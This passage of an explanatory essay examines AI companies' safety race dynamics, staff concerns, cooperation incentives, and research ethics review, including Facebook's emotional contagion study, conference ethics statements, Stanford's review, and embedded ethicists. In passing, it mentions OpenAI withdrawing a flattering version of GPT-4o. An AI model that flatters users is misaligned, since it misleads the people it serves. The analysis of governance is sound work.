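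In the race model, too, only a leader with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. But the model is a weaker justification for a second-place company that refuses to slow down. If every company's capability is known and the runner-up falls from 0.1 behind to 0.4 behind, the leader raises its precautions from 0.125 to 0.5. The runner-up therefore makes the race safer by dropping back, as long as no third company is close behind the leader.

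Anthropic could reply that companies differ in how much they care about safety, while the teams in the model all want the same things. If the careful company drops out, a careless one may win, and there will be less safety research at the frontier. The disagreement is about whether Anthropic's influence on its rivals does more good than the competitive pressure from its AI systems does harm. Nobody has measured either, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

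Policies like these are reasonable when a rival has already made a dangerous capability available to everyone, since withholding it would protect few people. They are riskier when every company has such a policy, because the least careful developer could then give all the others grounds to relax their requirements, including companies that would have preferred to keep them.

### Staff fears and investors

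*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The Axios article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The sources' accounts can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, but they do show that the disagreement included whether to build the next model at all.

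Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This differs from the race argument, because a company with no rivals can also put profit first. Public statements from the companies' leaders fit the race argument better. Sam Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Leaders who say this may sincerely want everyone to slow down, but a company gives up little by endorsing limits that do not yet exist.

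Anthropic had also listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. A listed company reports its results every quarter, and investors who are unhappy about a delay can sell their shares the same day. If a rival launches a product that week, executives may find it hard to tell whether the pressure comes from competitors or shareholders. But shareholders would also lose money in a catastrophe, and US law requires listed companies to disclose important risks. The listing gives Anthropic a new reason to hurry, but it is not evidence that the company has done so.

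Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training and held back models despite the competition. Cameron notes that Anthropic described its Mythos model as too dangerous for public release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and twice paused some of its training in 2026. A company can evidently stop for a while and stay in business, but these delays are weaker evidence on whether it could work at half its rivals' speed for two years.

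Some people at the companies want to keep the most advanced models internal. This would slow launches but not necessarily development, since a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one. The race would continue, but fewer outsiders would be able to see it. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### When competition becomes an excuse

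In a real market, precautions can win customers, whereas in the race model they only slow a company down. A bank may pay more for a model it trusts. A company that has to withdraw a product publicly, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, also loses some of the time it saved by hurrying. These incentives are strongest for faults that buyers can notice. Customers usually don't know whether testers had six days or six months, so a company may get no credit for giving them longer.

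Talk of a race may also help to create one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which is mainly about countries, warns that such talk encourages people to see each other as adversaries, making it harder to talk and easier to justify cutting corners. The model gives an idea of how much this could matter. For two companies that know nothing about anyone's capability, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 38%, even though the technology is the same. But companies can hardly agree to limit a rivalry they refuse to mention. They could describe the same pressure by saying "we would all benefit from a longer test" instead of "we must beat them", which invites a different response.

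Companies can also use competition as an excuse for choices they were free to make. Rival apps help explain why Facebook worried about people leaving, but not why it gave a comment thirty points instead of fifteen. Facebook made about $29 billion in profit in 2020, the year Zuckerberg ruled out any material loss of "meaningful social interactions", so it could have absorbed a small loss of engagement whatever its competitors did.

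A company's behaviour when the pressure eases shows whether rivals force its pace better than its explanations do. If they do force it, the company should test for longer when it has a comfortable lead, and it should welcome a rule that makes everybody wait. A company that does neither probably wanted to go fast anyway. The feed team's manager could ask herself what she would do if the rival app announced a two-month delay. If she would use the time to launch three more features, the rival was not the reason she limited her test to two weeks.

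### What cooperation requires

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines how companies could escape this situation. It treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from cooperating but each company may do better by leaving it to the others. Whether a company cooperates depends on how much it trusts the others to do the same. It also depends on what everyone gains if all cooperate and loses if nobody does, what a company loses by cooperating alone, and what it gains by being the only one that doesn't.

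Some invented payoffs show how these conditions interact. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both go slowly and 5 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. Let p be the chance that the rival goes slowly. Going slowly is the better choice if

10p + 2(1 − p) > 12p + 5(1 − p)

No value of p from 0 to 1 satisfies this, so trust alone cannot help. Even a company certain that its rival will go slowly does better by going fast. Suppose, however, that customers avoid a company that breaks a shared standard, so that going fast alone is worth only 8. Going slowly is then the better choice if p is above 60%. If the companies also share safety research, so that going slowly alone is worth 4, the threshold drops to about 33%.

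Askell and colleagues therefore recommend several measures together. They want companies to correct mistaken beliefs about how others are behaving, collaborate on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and create incentives to meet common standards. All of this requires some way to check what rivals are doing. If two companies agreed to test every model for two months, each would have to know when the other's testing began and whether the model changed in the meantime. Companies usually keep such facts secret. Their lawyers would also have to be sure that an agreement to delay products did not break competition law.

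In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic took a smaller step by testing each other's models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that each gave the other access to versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI left out GPT-5 because the model had not yet been released. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access, accusing the team of breaking a rule against using Anthropic's model Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said that the events were unrelated and that he expected competition to stay fierce. The exchange suggests that rivals can cooperate on safety without much trust, but it covered models already on sale and did not require either company to delay a launch.

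A government can reduce companies' need to trust one another by making them all wait. The June 2026 order goes only part of the way, because participation is voluntary and the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it. A company that waits 30 days cannot count on its rivals to wait as well.

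## Why does research ethics review miss most of this work, and can it start earlier?

In the United States, university researchers who want to experiment on people need approval from an institutional review board before they start, however fast their rivals are moving. The system grew out of medical scandals, above all the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974, and federal agencies later adopted shared regulations, known as the Common Rule, for research they fund or conduct. Most machine learning research does not get full review by these boards, and the rule does not cover most product development.

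### What a review board covers

A board, or the staff who screen its applications, first asks whether a project is research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. They then ask whether it involves a human subject. It does if the researchers intervene in a living person's life, interact with that person or use private information that identifies them. Some projects that meet both definitions are still exempt from full review because regulators consider them low-risk. For the rest, the board weighs the risks to the subjects against the expected benefits and checks how the researchers will obtain consent.

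A university team that trains a model to predict comments would probably fall outside review at the second question, because it works with old records with the names removed and never contacts the people who wrote the comments. If the team collects public posts instead, the project is likely to be exempt. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) adds that boards such as Stanford's do not count a project as human subjects research when its topic is an algorithm.

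Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, trace these gaps to an assumption that the risk to people depends on what data researchers obtain and how they obtain it, not on what they do with it afterwards. The assumption fails when researchers can combine datasets. In 2013, New York City released records of 173 million taxi rides with the drivers' medallion numbers disguised. Others quickly undid the disguise and could work out a driver's annual income and likely home address. One researcher guessed which drivers were devout Muslims from who stopped at prayer times. All of this was done with public data and without contacting any drivers.

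When Metcalf and Crawford were writing, the government had proposed removing most research on public data from review entirely. The final revision took effect in 2018 and kept such research exempt instead, so it still gets little scrutiny.

Boards also have to ignore most harm to people outside the study. Under a clause that Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024) quote in *Ethical AI governance*, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a university had built the pipeline that turned customers' addresses into insurance risk scores, its board might have asked whether the addresses were secure, but not whether the scores would raise prices across a neighbourhood. The clause exists because almost any finding could eventually hurt somebody, and a board with the power to judge effects on public policy could block research simply because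 its members disliked the likely conclusions.

Knight and colleagues warn against treating the American rules as universal. Australian committees, for example, also assess a project's merit and integrity. Knight and colleagues studied one institution's applications for AI-related research and concluded that existing committees can handle the ethical issues well enough. But they could only study projects that had reached a committee, and most of this work never does. Committees also judge a project at one point in time, and afterwards they rely mainly on reports from researchers and complaints from participants.

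### The emotional contagion experiment

Companies pay for their own product tests, so the Common Rule mostly does not cover those tests. The best-known example is an experiment on "emotional contagion" that Adam Kramer of Facebook published in 2014 with two university researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. In one experiment, each time a user loaded the feed, Facebook left out each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. A second experiment did the same with negative posts. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

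People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had similarly small effects in the opposite direction.

Word counts are a crude measure of mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word. Even if the counts were accurate, we could learn little from the average about the most vulnerable users. If one in a thousand of the roughly 155,000 people in each group had become seriously distressed, that would have been about 155 people per group, and the average would hardly have changed.

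No review board examined the experiment before it ran. Metcalf and Crawford found no sign that Facebook had used any independent review, and as a private company it did not have to. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, does have a board. According to the editor who handled the paper, the board approved his role because Facebook had invited him to help analyse data that already existed, which did not count as intervening in anyone's life. The board therefore considered only the analysis, although the published paper lists Hancock among the people who designed the research.

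Critics objected mainly that users had not knowingly agreed to take part. According to the paper, users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. The journal later published a statement of concern about this form of consent and users' inability to opt out.

Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and bioethics, defended product experiments by arguing that people suffer from an "A/B illusion", in which they question the new version of a product but take the old one for granted. Facebook's ordinary ranking already determined how many cheerful posts people saw, and nobody had consented to that either. Kramer said that the company wanted to check the common worry that friends' good news makes people feel left out, and that it was also concerned that friends' negativity might keep people away from the site.

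Medicine has the same problem. Researchers had doctors follow a checklist of accepted practices when inserting catheters in intensive care, which saved 1,500 lives in 18 months. The team then faced penalties because it had not obtained consent from every patient and doctor. A hospital that adopted the checklist without studying the results would have needed no approval.

Meyer is right that it makes little sense to regulate only the version of a change that somebody measures. Facebook could have permanently hidden the same posts from everyone, learned nothing and attracted less criticism. Strict rules for experiments alone would give companies a reason to launch untested changes or keep their findings secret. But if both the old feed and the new one can upset people, somebody ought to examine both, which is an argument for more deliberation. Metcalf and Crawford agree with Meyer that medical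 research rules are a poor fit for A/B tests. They still want enforceable standards, because data science has no clear line between research and ordinary practice that companies could use to decide what needs review.

### Review inside the company

Facebook announced its own research review procedure in October 2014. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described it in a 2016 law review article, *Evolving the IRB*. Facebook trained its researchers in privacy and ethics. Managers with relevant expertise read proposals and could send difficult ones to a group of employees from departments such as research, law and policy. Studies of emotions or particular groups of people got closer attention. Reviewers considered a study's likely benefits and possible harm, how it would protect personal data, and whether users would expect it.

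This procedure covered work that no university board would see, and reviewers who know a product can answer quickly. But the reviewers all worked for Facebook, and outsiders could not check which proposals they had changed or refused. The procedure also depended on someone recognising a proposal as sensitive research, and an engineer who adjusts the weight on comments may regard it as routine tuning. Facebook had the procedure in place when it changed its ranking to reward comments in January 2018, but most of the evidence of harm emerged after the launch.

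### Asking when the paper is finished

Academic conferences have some influence over company researchers because those researchers want to publish. At the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, 39% of papers had at least one author from industry. That year, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society.

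Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, about a paragraph. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, including 25% of theory papers and 2% of applications papers. The organisers allowed this for work with no foreseeable application. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Authors used "positive" and its synonyms 4.6 times per statement, and "negative" and its synonyms 3.6 times, although a word count cannot distinguish admitting a harm from denying one.

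Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors gave specific risks, as when one group pointed out that a worker who entered data wrongly could get a wrong recommendation from its algorithm. Others listed only benefits, or wrote that everything depended on how people used the work. The organisers had given confusing instructions, promising not to reject a paper solely because of its statement while warning that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite an early survey of 50 researchers, who tended to see the statement as a burden. Most had spent less than two hours on it.

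NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021 and added a question about societal impact to a checklist. As *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) shows, a later version asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, and authors who answer "no" should explain why. NeurIPS's current handbook (2026) still requires the checklist but instructs reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, because authors should not be penalized for being honest about a paper's limits. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "no" and explains that it mentions one benefit but does not address any negative impacts. This may be reasonable for a new statistical test, but it also shows that authors can satisfy the question with very little work.

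Reviewers can also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Volunteers read up to five papers each, mostly within two weeks in July, according to the call for ethics reviewers from NeurIPS (2026). They can recommend changes but cannot reject a paper. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds but rarely do.

### What authors change after an ethics flag

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied whether such flags change the research. They used ICLR, another large machine learning conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews. Among 47,893 submissions they found 2,498 with ethics flags, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of those papers, read each likely match by hand and confirmed 446. Then they compared the parts of the two versions that the flag concerned.

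| What authors changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 |
| Methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

Only 76 papers, or 17%, changed in substance. Some authors removed information that identified people, added safety tests or introduced consent. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. One author said in an interview that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

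The 17% may understate what flags achieve, because the study leaves out accepted ICLR papers, whose authors may have made changes while reviewers still had power over them, and projects abandoned because of a flag. Some flags were probably mistaken. It would also help to know how often authors redo experiments after a technical criticism, since people are reluctant to reopen a finished project for any reason. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review a project's ethics before the experiments are complete.

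### Asking before the money is released

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review does something close to this. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped to create it, says in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* that the university has "one point of leverage", which is the moment when researchers apply for internal funding. Since 2020, applicants for grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to complete the review before they receive any money. It works as follows:

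1. Applicants submit a statement of a page or more with their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will design the project to reduce them.
2. The institute judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the ones it wants to fund to an ethics panel, whose members come from fields such as computer science, history, medicine and philosophy.
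3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one of them from a different field. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, and the panel meets to discuss the hardest cases.
4. All applicants receive the comments. If the panel is worried about a project, the applicants must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or gives up.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute takes the final decision.

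The panel's exchange with applicants takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. In early statements, many applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for dealing with each risk, which the NeurIPS statement never did.

One team wanted to build AI tutors and could still choose what the system would optimise when the panel reviewed its plans. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups of students, and consult experts on educational equity throughout the project.

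In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, three of which had to reply more than once. It eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk the applicants had not mentioned.

In a survey covering 23 of the small projects, 58% of respondents said that the review had influenced their design, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 77%. All were willing to go through it again, though some only if they had to. Most of those who gave an opinion thought the panel should be able to reject proposals. Some engineers were wary, and one feared that the panel would stop research because of what it might lead to. One researcher said that the team had sat down to think of bad uses for their technology because they didn't want the panel to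 embarrass them.

The interviews give a more modest picture. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made, including one whose team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six more expected the review to affect their projects later. Another said the panel had raised a point about data collection too late, after the data had been collected. Some of the promises teams made were also weak. One team was developing a workplace stress sensor that employers could use for surveillance, and it satisfied the panel partly by promising to explain the sensor's privacy features in its papers.

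The people who run the review also wrote this evaluation, although they brought in outside interviewers. They had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The later figures show the review's growth more than its effect. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers who wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic realised that somebody could use their tool to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for help, and the panel began work on a framework for such misuse.

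### Does earlier review change more?

Earlier review should make changes easier. If the team building AI tutors had learned about the neglected students only after finishing its paper, it might have had to repeat a year of classroom trials. A conference also loses its power over authors once it rejects their paper, whereas Stanford's panel has the most influence early on, before researchers have much to lose by changing course.

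The evidence for a large difference is weaker than the argument for one. Stanford's 58% isn't comparable with ICLR's 17%, because the first is researchers' own opinion and the second comes from comparing documents. If we count only concrete changes that interviewees could name, Stanford's share is four in 16, or 25%. Even that comparison is rough, because the ICLR sample included only papers that had worried a reviewer, while many Stanford proposals worried nobody. Early reviewers also face the Collingridge dilemma, because they must judge a project before anyone knows much about what it will become.

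Stanford's procedure depends on a project staying close to what the applicants proposed. Bernstein and colleagues planned to follow up through the annual reports that grant holders already write. If a product team changes direction every month, an annual check would cover only one of the year's twelve directions.

A company could tie ethics review to its allocation of people and computing power, since it has no outside funder to withhold a grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest attaching a review to the approval of new staff or interns. For the feed team, the review would fit naturally with the quarterly plan, in which the company assigns engineers and sets a target such as a 2% rise in comments. The team makes about 120 changes a quarter and its reviewers can examine only 48, but they could easily examine one plan. If they did so while the previous quarter's work was finishing, the review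 need not delay anything. They could also question the target itself, which the engineers seldom get to discuss once a sprint has begun.

Reviewers would not learn from the plan about a harmful change that somebody thought of in week five. The company could require the team to return for review before using a new kind of personal data, reaching a new group of users or pursuing a different target. But engineers would have to notice when a change met one of these conditions, and a cache that keeps deleted data for 72 hours might meet none of them.

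A company would find the panel's independence harder to reproduce. Stanford's institute does not depend on any particular project going ahead, and researchers who dislike the panel's advice can look for money elsewhere. In a company, the executive who assigns the engineers usually wants the product, and would have to let someone else hold the engineers back. A company willing to do that could easily review its aims every quarter. For choices that come up between reviews, it would need someone close enough to the work to notice them, a role that ethics teams inside some US-funded AI consortia try to fill.

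## Does placing a social scientist in the team change what is built?

An embedded ethicist is an ethicist or social scientist who works inside a technical team for weeks or longer. She can hear about choices that never reach a review panel. On the feed team, she would attend planning meetings and could ask about a new comment weight before anybody wrote the code. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a cache keeps deleted data for 72 hours, she might ask whether the people who deleted the data know.

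Social scientists took on such roles partly because commenting on research from outside had achieved little. In the early 1990s, the Human Genome Project began funding studies of its own ethical, legal and social implications, known as ELSI research. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this work occasionally influenced policy, but many critics thought it could not do what its sponsors had asked. Social scientists then looked for more collaborative roles, as Balmer (2016) recounts in *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*.

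The best-documented method is Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). Erik Fisher, lead author of *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, developed it while he was a humanities adviser to the University of Colorado's engineering college. In 2003, Congress called for nanotechnology programmes to integrate research on social and ethical concerns into their technical work, but nobody had a clear method for doing so. To find one, Fisher spent 33 months with an engineering laboratory at the university.

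### One decision in four boxes

A STIR study usually lasts 12 weeks. The embedded researcher interviews the participants at the beginning and end, watches them work, and meets each of them regularly to talk through a decision. Together they fill in a sheet with four boxes. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) gives the example of a doctoral student in Colorado who was trying to grow carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon) inside a fibre.

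| Box | What goes in it | The student's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A decision that someone has to make | Can we grow nanotubes in a fibre? |
| Considerations | Whatever bears on the decision | No known use, but worth trying; the fibre's size and properties; the experimental procedure |
| Alternatives | The available courses of action | Ferrocene as the catalyst, or perhaps ferrofluid |
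| Outcomes | What the person chose and what followed | Ferrocene failed and ferrofluid worked |

Anthony Stavrianakis (2015), an anthropologist who later carried out STIR studies himself, retells the story in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*. The laboratory's director had specified ferrocene as the only catalyst, the substance that makes the nanotubes grow. The discussion began when the student called it messy, a remark that would normally have led nowhere. Over several weeks, Fisher and the student worked out what was wrong with ferrocene and what might replace it. The student could think of no alternative at first, but ferrofluid, a liquid full of tiny magnetic particles, came up later and proved better for both the experiment and the environment. The student also changed how to dispose of waste, drew up safety rules, and based part of a dissertation on the new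 catalyst.

Fisher calls this kind of change midstream modulation because it adjusts work already under way instead of imposing a new direction. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes three stages. In de facto modulation, social considerations already influence the work, but nobody has noticed. Modulation becomes reflexive when the researcher recognises this influence, and deliberate when the researcher changes something as a result. The student's dislike of ferrocene began as a complaint, became a consideration once the two of them had written it down, and then became a reason to switch catalysts.

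Many conversations stop at the second stage. Fisher worked closely with three graduate engineers in Colorado for 12 weeks. All three became more aware of the influences on their work, but only one changed how they did it. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the pilot, Fisher had tried only to make the engineers aware that they could change their decisions.

Some STIR researchers turn the boxes into four questions: what are you doing, why, how could you do it differently, and who might care? An engineer on the feed team might answer that she is cutting the comment weight on political posts because angry threads drive people away, and that she could instead cut it only for comments between strangers. The last question could lead her to consider the tenants' group, which depends on its members' replies, without anybody telling her to.

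STIR researchers differ on how much an embedded researcher should contribute. Yaddanapudi and colleagues tell embedded researchers not to introduce their own values or suggestions, so that participants examine the values they already hold. Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, proposed experiments and brought in arguments from moral philosophy. If his participants changed their minds, they may have been responding to him as much as to the four boxes.

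### Results from 30 laboratories

With money from the US National Science Foundation, Fisher then coordinated 30 studies in 13 countries, in laboratories working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other emerging fields. According to Fisher's final report, researchers came to see their work differently in 28 of the 30 studies. Deliberation on values increased in 25, and 20 recorded practical changes to procedures or the direction of research.

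The embedded researchers were free to ignore the protocol. Eleven studies used it frequently to structure conversations, 11 used it infrequently, and eight did not use it in this way. Fisher gives the results as percentages, which convert to these counts:

| | Deliberation on social questions | Changes in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Used the protocol (22 studies) | 21 (95%) | 20 (90%) |
| Did not use it this way (8 studies) | 4 (50%) | 0 |

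All 11 studies with frequent use recorded changes in practice, which leaves nine of the 11 with infrequent use.

In *STIR*, an annual report on the programme, Fisher and Guston (2012) describe some of the changes. One environmental engineer called a discussion of how his laboratory disposed of nanomaterials a waste of time. Soon afterwards he stopped throwing them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste. The group could not decide, but he concluded that the discussion had exposed a gap in policy. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients after its researchers talked about responsible innovation.

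Other changes had less to do with the interests of people outside the laboratory. One group found a new approach to a failed experiment, and another shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. One researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He made no progress with the wet part of the cycle and switched to the dry part, an idea that had come up during the protocol. Knowing what sticks to plates could matter to the people who eat from them, but the switch also produced better data.

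Fisher presents the gains in efficiency as a strength because they show that social scientists need not slow research down. But counting these gains as "changes in practice" means the term covers more than ethical deliberation. A feed team that used the protocol to speed up its model could count as a success in a table like this one even if no user was better off.

The conversations seemed to help researchers notice that they were making choices. When political scientist Shannon Conley arrived at her first laboratory, its director told her, "We don't really make decisions around here." By the end of one session, a researcher there had concluded that he was making one. Fisher and Guston report that other investigators commonly met the same denial at first and saw it fade over several weeks. This addresses the problem in the 72-hour cache case, where the engineer sees nothing to discuss.

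### Did the protocol cause the changes?

The difference between 20 of 22 and none of eight is too large to put down to luck. If the 20 studies with changes had fallen at random among all 30, the chance that every one of them would have used the protocol is

C(22, 20) / C(30, 20) = 231 / 30,045,015

or about 1 in 130,000. (C(22, 20) is the number of ways to choose 20 studies from 22.) But the investigators chose whether to use the protocol, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

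Fisher's table shows changes in 20 of the 22 studies that kept using the protocol and in none of the eight that gave it up, but this could happen even if the protocol had no effect. Suppose 20 of the 30 laboratories would have changed something after any long series of conversations, and the other ten would have changed nothing. If investigators kept using the protocol in those 20 and in two of the others, but gave it up in the remaining eight because the researchers were impatient, the results would match the table exactly.

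The studies were also less independent than the calculation assumes. Ten doctoral students were to carry out two each, and an investigator who disliked the protocol may have avoided it both times. If only four or five people ran the eight studies without it, the table partly reflects differences between those people and their colleagues. The investigators also reported their own results. Someone who filled in a sheet every week had a written record to check for changes, while someone who only talked with the researchers could have missed a change or been unable to connect it to the conversations.

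Laboratories that agreed to take part were probably more open to the idea than those that refused. That doesn't explain the difference in the table, since all 30 had agreed, but it makes the overall rate of 66% a poor guide to what would happen in a team ordered to cooperate by its manager.

Schuurbiers came closer to a controlled comparison. He studied eight doctoral students in molecular biology, at Delft in the Netherlands and at Arizona State University. For 12 weeks he spent 8 to 12 hours a week in each laboratory and regularly went through the protocol with four of the students. The other four, his "controls", only did the interviews at the beginning and end. Those interviews could show whether attitudes changed without the protocol, but he did not follow the controls' daily work, so he could not compare changes in practice. The controls also belonged to the same research groups as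 the other four students.

Even a close observer has trouble telling what caused a change. One student found a calculation error while preparing to explain his work to Schuurbiers, but he was also preparing a presentation for colleagues and said both had made him think. The cause was clearer after a group meeting where Schuurbiers pointed out that researchers were opening cupboards with the gloves they had worn to handle a harmful chemical. A heated debate about safety rules followed, and within days several people had started wearing their lab coats again. One had kept a clean, ironed coat on his chair, waiting for somebody else to wear one first.

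The lab coats came about more because of a frank remark in front of the whole group than because of the four boxes. The episode also shows that an outsider can change what people feel able to do among colleagues, which would be useful on a feed team where several engineers privately dislike a launch.

A year and a half later, according to Fisher and Guston, the director of one of Schuurbiers's laboratories said that only some of the changes had lasted. He thought a change lasted only when it served the student's own research. By the same logic, engineers on a feed team might keep a habit that saves them debugging time and drop one that protects the tenants' group, unless the company gave them a reason to keep both.

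### New reasons for the same decision

Schuurbiers distinguishes two kinds of learning. In first-order learning, people get better at what they already want to do, for example by planning experiments more efficiently or following safety rules. In second-order learning, they examine the aims and assumptions behind the work. Most of his examples of second-order learning did not change any decision he could observe.

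One Delft student had to insert either a human or a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He and his supervisors had discussed only technical considerations, such as which version was available and how well it would work. In a session with Schuurbiers, he said he had chosen the mouse gene partly because the human one would put "a piece of human" in a microbe. Schuurbiers asked why this mattered if a gene is just a sequence that a machine can copy, and they then discussed public attitudes and moral theories.

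This is deliberation of a kind, and the student found it worthwhile, but he had already picked the mouse gene. According to Stavrianakis, when Schuurbiers presented the example to the other investigators in 2010, Fisher asked whether anyone had kept thinking about the concern or whether it had come up again later. Fisher said he would care if there were consequences. Schuurbiers objected that Fisher was now demanding practical results from reflection that had its own value.

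Fisher's demand is reasonable when the aim is to change what a team builds. Expecting an effect within 12 weeks is less reasonable, because the effect may appear years later, when the student faces a similar choice with more authority. Nobody has followed enough participants for long enough to find out whether it does.

The students also discussed who should pay for science. They argued that researchers need freedom because nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful, yet private organisations with practical aims funded most of their projects. When Schuurbiers asked how a funder should choose between projects, they saw the difficulty. But a doctoral student can't change how a university pays for research, just as an engineer on the feed team can't decide to stop ordering posts by predicted engagement. An embedded ethicist can discuss a project's aims with people at this level, but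 someone more senior would have to take part for the discussion to change those aims.

Changes in what people say are easier to find than changes in what they build. Yaddanapudi and colleagues held weekly sessions with five early-career researchers in a large German COVID-19 project, one of whom dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. Another at first described the social side of the work as the security of the facility and keeping friends interested. Twelve weeks later, the same participant talked about benefiting the society that had paid for the research, and counted anyone in a public space as having a stake in it. The change may be real, but there was no comparison group, and after a dozen conversations about society a participant can also tell what sort of answer interests the interviewer.

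### Twelve weeks in a team that ships every two

STIR Sessions, a page run by people who use the method, reports more than 80 studies worldwide. But most of the detailed evidence comes from laboratories, where the pace is slower. Fisher and the nanotube student talked for several weeks before settling on a new catalyst. In that time, the feed team would have finished a two-week sprint and perhaps its A/B test.

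A visitor with Schuurbiers's timetable would spend 96 to 144 hours with the feed team over 12 weeks. If she met each of two engineers weekly and discussed one decision per meeting, they would cover 24 decisions while the team made 120 changes. The team's reviewers could handle 48 in the same period. But she could choose her 24 after watching the work, whereas reviewers see what the team sends them. An engineer who has talked through the comment weight with her might also ask the same questions about the next change without her.

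In one of the few studies close to software, researchers interviewed a data analyst at a US public university, whose work included forecasting enrolment, 12 times over four months about how she handled students' data. She changed some of her practices to give privacy more weight and made plans for managing and documenting data. This suggests that the protocol can work with someone who works with data. But she worked largely alone and had no product to launch, so the study can't show whether a team under pressure to ship would have done the same.

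Other researchers have adapted the method to fit shorter or busier projects. In the Dutch process industry, three project leaders met regularly with a critical outsider while they were still planning construction and engineering work. They used the protocol with a list of technical, organisational and external complications, and the discussions led them to consider a wider range of issues. This resembles talking to a software company's product owner before the quarter begins, when she can still change the target.

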